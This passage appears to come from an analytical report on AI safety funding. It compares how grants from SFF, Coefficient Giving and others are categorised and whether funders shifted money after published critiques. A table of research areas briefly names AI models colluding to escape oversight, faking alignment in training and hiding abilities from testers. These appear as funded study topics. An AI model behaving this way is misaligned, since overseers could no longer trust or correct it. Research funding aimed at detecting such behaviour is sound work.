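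Grants in the 2026 round are also harder to attribute to a donor, because Tallinn and Moskovitz jointly funded many of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz for Epoch. An analyst measuring how much the field relies on SFF should count all $646,000, while one measuring its reliance on Moskovitz should add the $542,000 to what he gives through Good Ventures.

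### What the money was for

Nearly every SFF grant in 2025 was for general support, so the list rarely shows what work the money would pay for. MIRI was due $1,607,000, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. Most of that money probably belongs under advocacy, because MIRI had moved to communications and policy in 2024, but an analyst who knew MIRI for its mathematical research might put it under agent foundations.

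Other disagreements come from different definitions of AI safety. SFF's 2025 list includes $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, all from the evaluators on SFF's fairness track. McAleese left fairness out of his definition, so he would probably have excluded this grant.

A much larger case is the $30 million in general support that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. The genealogy includes this grant in its 2017 total of $43.2 million. Someone who thinks OpenAI's main effect was to speed up AI development could reasonably leave it out, lowering that year's total by 69%.

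Funders' own headings can also mislead. Barnes's filter missed the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator because Open Philanthropy had filed its grant under capacity building. Kairos also helps to train people, and part of its work is to develop expertise in AI safety and policy. But Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026) shows a $195,000 grant to Kairos in June 2025 under "Navigating Transformative AI", so the same filter would keep it.

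### Coefficient Giving from 2024 to 2025

These problems all affect the apparent growth of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Comparing McAleese's figure for 2024 with Manifund's for 2025 suggests that its AI safety grants rose more than sixfold in one year. Its own figures for technical safety, security and field-building show that they roughly doubled.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
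|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count, then Manifund's | $63.6m | $409m | 6.4 times |
| The funder's own total for three kinds of work | $168m | $351m | 2.1 times |

McAleese's figure can't include much field-building. Coefficient Giving put technical safety research alone at $46 million for 2024. If he counted all of that, only $17.6 million is left for governance, security and field-building together. Manifund used a broader category, adding up Coefficient Giving's 2025 totals for its AI programme and its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund.

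McAleese also made his count in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy may not have published all its grants for the previous year. The changes in category and coverage multiply the apparent growth by about three (6.4 / 2.1 ≈ 3). This factor is approximate because the funder's own series leaves out at least some of its governance work, which may have grown at a different rate. Even so, funding roughly doubled in one year, which is a large increase, though smaller than the one in the outside tallies.

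### A minimum and a maximum

The analyst who sorted SFF's 2025 grants by cause gave each cause a minimum and a maximum total, which is a better way to handle recipients that do several kinds of work. The analyst looked briefly at the websites of 89 organisations and assigned one or two causes to each. The minimum counts only grants to organisations that the analyst was confident worked mainly or entirely on that cause. The maximum also counts the full grant to every organisation with that cause as one of its two.

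If A<sub>k</sub> is the money for organisations that work on cause k alone, and M<sub>k</sub> is the money for those that combine it with something else, then

minimum = A<sub>k</sub>

maximum = A<sub>k</sub> + M<sub>k</sub>

midpoint = A<sub>k</sub> + M<sub>k</sub> / 2

The analyst used the midpoint as a best guess. In millions of dollars, the results were:

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
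|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.2 | 30.6 | 29.4 |
| Biosecurity | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The total was $34.2 million, so AI's share was between 82% and 89%. The minimums add up to $31.8 million, so mixed organisations received about $2.5 million, or 7% of the money. The maximums add up to more than the total because they count each mixed grant under both of its causes.

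The analyst considered only the past two years of each organisation's work, because many had recently moved into AI. That is sensible for general support, which pays for what an organisation does now. But the range covers only the organisations the analyst recognised as mixed, so the true figure could fall outside it if an organisation has a second line of work that its website barely mentions. The analyst claimed no expertise on most recipients, but would have been extremely surprised if corrections had changed any cause's share by more than a few percent.

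The range for AI is narrow partly because AI recipients were easy to identify. Most of SFF's recipients work on AI under almost any definition. Separating advocacy from policy research would be much harder, since one organisation often uses the same general support for both.

### Sorting an invented portfolio

Suppose a funder gives $100 million to seven kinds of recipient. The last three do mixed work and receive general support.

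| Recipient | Grants | Share of staff time spent on advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical laboratories | $40m | 0% |
| Training programmes | $16m | 0% |
| Policy research institutes | $8m | 0% |
| Campaign groups | $4m | 100% |
| Think tank that mostly publishes research | $14m | 30% |
| Think tank that mostly briefs politicians | $6m | 60% |
| Technical non-profit with a small campaign team | $12m | 10% |

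The share that goes to advocacy depends on the sorting rule:

| Rule | Advocacy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Count only groups that do nothing else (the minimum) | $4m | 4% |
| Leave out mixed recipients altogether | $4m of $68m | 6% |
| Assign each recipient to its main activity | $10m | 10% |
| Divide each grant by staff time | $13m | 13% |
| Split mixed grants equally (the midpoint) | $20m | 20% |
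| Count every group that does any advocacy (the maximum) | $36m | 36% |

Advocacy's share varies ninefold, even though every analyst here has complete records and adds them up correctly. A donor who thought advocacy should get 15% of funding would conclude that it was badly underfunded if they used the minimum, but overfunded if they used the midpoint.

Dividing by staff time is the best of these rules for finding out what the money bought. The midpoint is too high because the mixed recipients spend only 28% of their money on advocacy, not half. Grant databases don't record staff time, though, so the analyst has to ask the recipients for it.

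Asking only the largest mixed recipients a few questions would improve the tally more than carefully sorting many small grants. Suppose the think tank with $14 million replies that 30% of its work is advocacy. The analyst can then count $4.2 million as advocacy and $9.8 million as research, which narrows the range from 4%–36% to about 8%–26%.

If the minimum of one category's range is above the maximum of another's, the first category is larger under every rule. Technical research gets more than advocacy under every rule, because its minimum is $40 million and advocacy's maximum is $36 million. Policy research could receive anything from $8 million to $28 million, so whether it gets more than advocacy depends on the rule.

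### Which findings survive

Open Philanthropy also leads SFF whichever totals are compared. Its lowest total, $176.8 million, exceeds SFF's highest, $152 million, even though the SFF figure includes other causes and runs to 2025.

The field has also grown far more than differences in how funding is categorized could explain. Manifund's total of $566 million for 2025 is about 60 times Farquhar's estimate for 2017. If broader categories tripled the 2025 figure, as they seem to have done in the comparison for Coefficient Giving, the field still grew about twentyfold.

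Barnes's main finding partly holds. Whether we use his total or the funder's later ones, evaluations were the largest item and spending on other technical research fell. But his figures for evaluations' share (68%) and for the fall (83%) are unreliable.

The genealogy's most striking numbers are unreliable, largely because they start from very small amounts. The compiler found $1.04 million for interpretability, less than Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant of $1.67 million, so one missing grant could more than double the category's total. The 46-fold rise in governance funding is unreliable for the same reason, and the claim that governments overtook philanthropists depends on treating announced budgets as grants.

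Estimates of advocacy's share of the money are also unreliable. They range from 1% to 15%, and differences in how analysts classify the money could alone produce a range that wide. Green-Lowe's finding that researchers outnumber advocates is more reliable because he classified people by job, so an organisation with both researchers and lobbyists was included in both counts. An analyst could use the same staff lists to divide each organisation's general support between research and advocacy, which would give a better estimate of advocacy's share than any of the grant records can.

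## Whether funders changed their allocations afterwards

Funders have changed their allocations since these analyses appeared, and some of the changes match what the analysts recommended, though that could be coincidence. A change looks like a response to an analysis if it came later, went in the direction the analyst recommended, and increased both the category's funding and its share of the budget. The funder should also have explained the change in the analyst's terms, ideally by citing the analysis.

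Although a grantmaker can absorb an argument without citing it, an explanation is needed because a change can easily meet the other conditions by accident. For example, in 2017 Farquhar worried that policymakers would get too little guidance on long-run strategy. Two years later Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million, which must have raised governance's share, and called policy advice one of the most important gaps it was aware of. Perhaps someone there had read Farquhar's tally, but Open Philanthropy could just as easily have noticed the gap itself.

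Shares matter because most AI safety budgets have been growing. Suppose a funder's budget doubles from $100 million to $200 million, and its grants for advocacy rise from $10 million to $16 million. Advocates have 60% more money, but their share has fallen from 10% to 8%. In general

new share / old share = growth of the category / growth of the budget

where growth is the later amount divided by the earlier one. Here that is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. Advocacy got only 6% of the extra $100 million, less than its old share, so the funder's priorities moved slightly away from it.

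### The 2025 call for technical research

Barnes published his count in October 2024. By early March 2025, Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for the kinds of technical work that he thought it had neglected. *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants mostly of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three.

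| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to expose weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether AIs could collude to escape oversight |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Finding out when a model pretends to be aligned during training |
| Transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Watching a model's internal activity for signs of harmful actions |
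| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | New plans for aligning AI far more capable than people |

These areas cover nearly everything that Barnes had called direct work, including interpretability, robustness, theory and control. They also include some evaluations. The 2023 benchmark call had ruled out tests of alignment, but Open Philanthropy now wanted to know which rules a model would break and whether it could hide dangerous abilities from its testers. Anyone who sorted grants by title, as Barnes did, would put both kinds of test under evaluations and miss the change.

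The money followed. Technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants, which Coefficient Giving attributed partly to the call. If that sum falls within its wider total for technical safety, security and field-building, the shares are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46m | $157m | 3.4 times |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | 2.1 times |
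| Technical safety's share | 27% | 45% | 1.6 times |

Technical research took $111 million of the extra $183 million, or 61%.

But Barnes's complaint was about the split within technical research, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave no separate figure for evaluations in his letter on 2025. To keep their 2024 share of 54%, evaluations would have needed about $85 million in 2025, up from $25 million. Open Philanthropy opened a new call for capability evaluations at about the same time, but reaching $85 million would have taken 17 grants at the $5 million maximum. Other technical work therefore very probably gained share. Funding for that work also probably passed its 2022 level of $62 million, unless evaluations received more than $95 million.

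The change came after Barnes's post and went the way he wanted. Open Philanthropy's staff had seen the post, since Nadeau replied to it. But Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for spending more. Berger wrote that better models were raising the returns to technical research, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems and try out countermeasures. A year later he added that the work was now limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a lack of useful research approaches.

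That argument is about what the next dollar would achieve, whereas Barnes had mostly argued from how the money was divided. It would have justified more technical grants even if evaluations had received only 10% of the budget in 2024. It also fits Open Philanthropy's decision to start a second evaluations call, which the funder would have had less reason to do if Barnes had persuaded it that evaluations took too much of the money.

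The call was partly a test of demand for this kind of funding. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million and had more available if the proposals were good enough. Its annual technical grants rose by nearly three times that amount, although some of the increase may be unrelated to the call. The increase suggests that many proposals were above the funding bar, which is better evidence of a gap than Barnes could get from the grant database.

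Another funder has since decided that evaluations were still short of money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, of which $763,000, or 66%, was for evaluations. Founders Pledge funded FAR.AI's work on manipulation, a six-month task force at the non-profit Apart Research, and a public dashboard that makes test results comparable across models. Its reason was that the EU's AI Office would gain power to enforce rules on leading models in August 2026 but lacked the capacity to test them properly. This partly answers Barnes's fear that nobody would act on the tests, because a regulator with binding powers can act even if a developer doesn't want to.

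### Interpretability and theory

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* claimed in 2026 that interpretability had far too few grants for its number of papers. That claim came too late to have influenced Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, in which transparency was already the largest group, with seven of the 21 areas.

Theoretical research of the kind MIRI began has done less well. In the 2025 call, Open Philanthropy argued that safety methods for AI far beyond human ability would probably require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how these systems behave. But it mostly wanted theory about trained neural networks, such as why they generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Agent foundations fits best under conceptual research and new plans for aligning superintelligence, and Open Philanthropy set a high bar for both. It also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators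 already knew.

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* recommended hiring people who could judge conceptual work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy instead lost three of its longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy: Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson. Berger wrote that he might rebuild an AI research team in 2026, mainly to turn other people's theoretical work into plans for grants.

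Several funders have nevertheless paid for theory since 2024:

- Open Philanthropy gave $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a non-profit that studies mathematically how neural networks develop during training. It also made a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research connecting AI safety with computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require.
- SFF recommended $79,000 in 2025 for the Agent Foundations Field Network's work on algorithm design, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its grant list.
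- In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.
- ARIA, the British research agency, has a $74 million programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

The $10 million is 27 times what SFF gave three theory groups in its 2024 round. But it is only about 1% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to its wider AI portfolio in 2026, whereas those three groups received about 2% of SFF's round. Theory's share of Coefficient Giving's money is probably higher than 1%, because the $160 million for Resolution is for "rigorous alignment research", some of which may be mathematical.

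None of this shows a change of mind about agent foundations. Coefficient Giving described the Tsimerman grant as an example of fast grantmaking, since it approved the money 12 days after the first conversation. Mathematicians at the new institute may work on MIRI's old problems, or they may spend all their time on neural networks.

### Advocacy

Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP. Green-Lowe began his series in May, so it can't have caused the hire. He gave the funder credit for the hire but thought it was too late and too small a step.

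The hire may not have been a grantmaker either. In March, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy was expanding its communications staff and that a director of government relations would probably start within about a month. If this was the same person, the job was mainly to speak for Open Philanthropy, and Green-Lowe's complaint about who assessed the grants still applied. Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June, a few weeks after the series began. That fits his argument better, although Longview may have planned the job earlier.

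In 2024, Congress passed no meaningful AI legislation, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and a well-organised lobby against safety rules emerged. Green-Lowe would have taken these failures as a reason to fund more advocates, but Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had helped to cause the backlash. He noted that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. Open Philanthropy's first call for governance proposals covered six subjects, including law, international governance and strategic analysis, but not advocacy as such.

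By autumn 2025 the tone was warmer. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen said they valued policy proposals, such as California's SB 53, to make large developers adopt safety practices, as well as efforts to build public awareness of AI's risks. But they had funded only some of the policy work they listed. They also stressed that safety should stay bipartisan and that they were sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms.

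Open Philanthropy did make some grants explicitly for advocacy. A November 2025 copy of its grant list includes $2,320,000 for Global Shield and $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, both for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. If both grants date from 2025, they make up about 2% of the $140 million its governance team directed that year. Other grantees use general support for advocacy, so the true share must be higher. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. He knows the city's politics well, which is the sort of experience Green-Lowe wanted funders to look for when hiring.

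Longview came closest to describing the gap in Green-Lowe's terms when, in 2025, it listed US policy advocacy among the underfunded areas its AI team had supported, though it gave no amount. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI Security Institute. It explained that political support for the institute had weakened and that defending it would cost far less than rebuilding it later. Those reasons apply to one campaign at a particular time and don't depend on the ratio of researchers to advocates.

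SFF was already friendlier to advocacy, having funded CAIP before Green-Lowe wrote. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), an evaluator in SFF's 2026 round, describes the priorities Tallinn set for it. They include certificates for large data centres, speed limits on training, liability laws and a global off-switch. Most of these would require legislation, and therefore lobbying. Tallinn also wanted what he calls constructive efforts, which accept that powerful AI may arrive anyway and try to make it go well. SFF's main round recommended $63.64 million for both kinds of work, but many of the grants were for general support, so an analyst would have to examine them individually to find advocacy's share.

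The largest single sum came from a company, Anthropic, which gave $20 million to Public First Action. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave the same figure as their best guess of what all direct advocacy received in a year. If that guess is roughly right, the gift could have doubled the money available for political work without any change in what philanthropists gave. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt, so the gift is weak evidence of how funders rank advocacy against research.

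Advocacy funding has almost certainly grown since 2025, but it is much harder to say whether advocacy's share of total funding has grown. Manifund's figures imply that funding for the whole field will grow 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026, partly because Manifund counted more funders. If advocacy had $20 million in 2025, it would need about $65 million in 2026 to keep the same share.

Dickens also identified a gap in work on AI and animals. SFF added a round for animal welfare in 2026, with $2 million to $4 million to give, but it seems to have been broadening its interests rather than responding to Dickens. The round's theme was animal welfare in general, and SFF opened rounds of the same size for climate change and human self-enhancement at the same time.

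### Dependence on one funder

Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving's share of the listed money will fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. This is in line with Todd's request in December 2024 for a wider spread of funders, but the reasons for the fall have little to do with him.

The OpenAI Foundation became a major funder because OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation left it with a large stake in the company. Much of its giving is outside AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local organisations, such as arts groups, news outlets and charities that help people find housing. That money makes AI-related philanthropy less concentrated, but it doesn't fund groups studying how to control a misaligned model.

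Practically all of SFF's growth from 2025 to 2026 came from Moskovitz, whose foundation already supplied most of Coefficient Giving's AI money. He supplied $29 million of the 2026 main round, which leaves about $34.6 million from Tallinn and any other donors. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected total for 2025 at about the same amount, $34.92 million.

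Moskovitz's gift to SFF helps with one problem of concentrated funding, the blind spots of a single team of grantmakers, because SFF's evaluators can recommend projects that Coefficient Giving's staff overlooked or disliked. It does much less for an organisation that worries about losing all its funding if one donor changes his mind.

Lightcone Commons may do more to bring in new donors. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, explains that anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year can join as a funder, choose which evaluators to follow and add their own. Funders who like the same project split its cost. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3%. Zvi expected the first round to give about $20 million, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026. The initial money comes partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so at first the platform mostly adds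 another set of evaluators. Manifund planned to add its grants to Trace, which would let outsiders track how much money comes from other donors.

Oliver Habryka's case for the platform addressed a different problem from Todd's. He argued that most philanthropists fail to give their money away well, because building a foundation takes years and applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves. The need was becoming urgent because staff and investors at Anthropic and OpenAI might soon be able to sell their shares and start giving.

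A fall in AI stocks could shrink all of the new money at once, even if no single funder supplied more than a fifth of the field's money. Shapira describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and many of the donors Habryka expects would be selling shares in the same two companies.

Other funders have supported some of the work on Todd's list. Longview started a Digital Minds Fund and helped build up research on digital sentience, and Macroscopic also supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Good Ventures still limited what it would fund. In its October 2025 appeal, Open Philanthropy said that the range of good projects outside Good Ventures' scope had "gradually shifted over time", but its example was some conservative groups working on AI policy, much like the Republican-leaning think tanks on Todd's list.

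### Other explanations for the changes

A larger overall budget accounts for much of the rise in dollars. Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and Good Ventures was eager to give faster. But that growth alone doesn't explain why technical research's share rose from 27% to 45%.

New staff explain the change better. Favaloro took over technical safety from Cotra in late 2024 and built a team. Coefficient Giving also changed its approval process so that the team could make grants from the 2025 call faster. By 2026 a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Senior hiring takes a long time, so the search for a new head probably began before Barnes published.

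The timing of Barnes's post is another problem. People tend to write about a category when its funding looks unusually low, and unusually low funding often rises the next year regardless. When Barnes wrote in October 2024, the programme had few staff, an upcoming change of leader and one large call for benchmarks. Some recovery was likely even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had read his post.

Coefficient Giving most often cites faster progress in AI as its reason for increasing its grants. Its leaders came to think that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and they wanted organisations to start growing before a possible wave of new donations. This explains both the speed and the size of the increase in 2026. Funders would want to cite this reason because it makes them look responsive to events rather than to critics, but the dates support it, since AI systems improved quickly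 in 2025 and the grants grew with them.

Political events explain more of the advocacy and evaluation grants. Founders Pledge paid for tests of manipulation because the EU had set a deadline, and for British polling because it feared that ministers would let the AI Security Institute decline.

Coefficient Giving and Founders Pledge did not credit any outside tally or claim of a funding gap when they explained these changes, and no other large funder appears to have done so. The closest Coefficient Giving came was praising AISTOF, which credits another funder's grants rather than an outsider's analysis.

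The clearest acknowledged response came from an individual donor, Richard Ngo, who sold more of his OpenAI shares because of Todd's post. Todd had also influenced funding more directly before publishing his advice. He was an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, where his views helped decide who got Tallinn's money.
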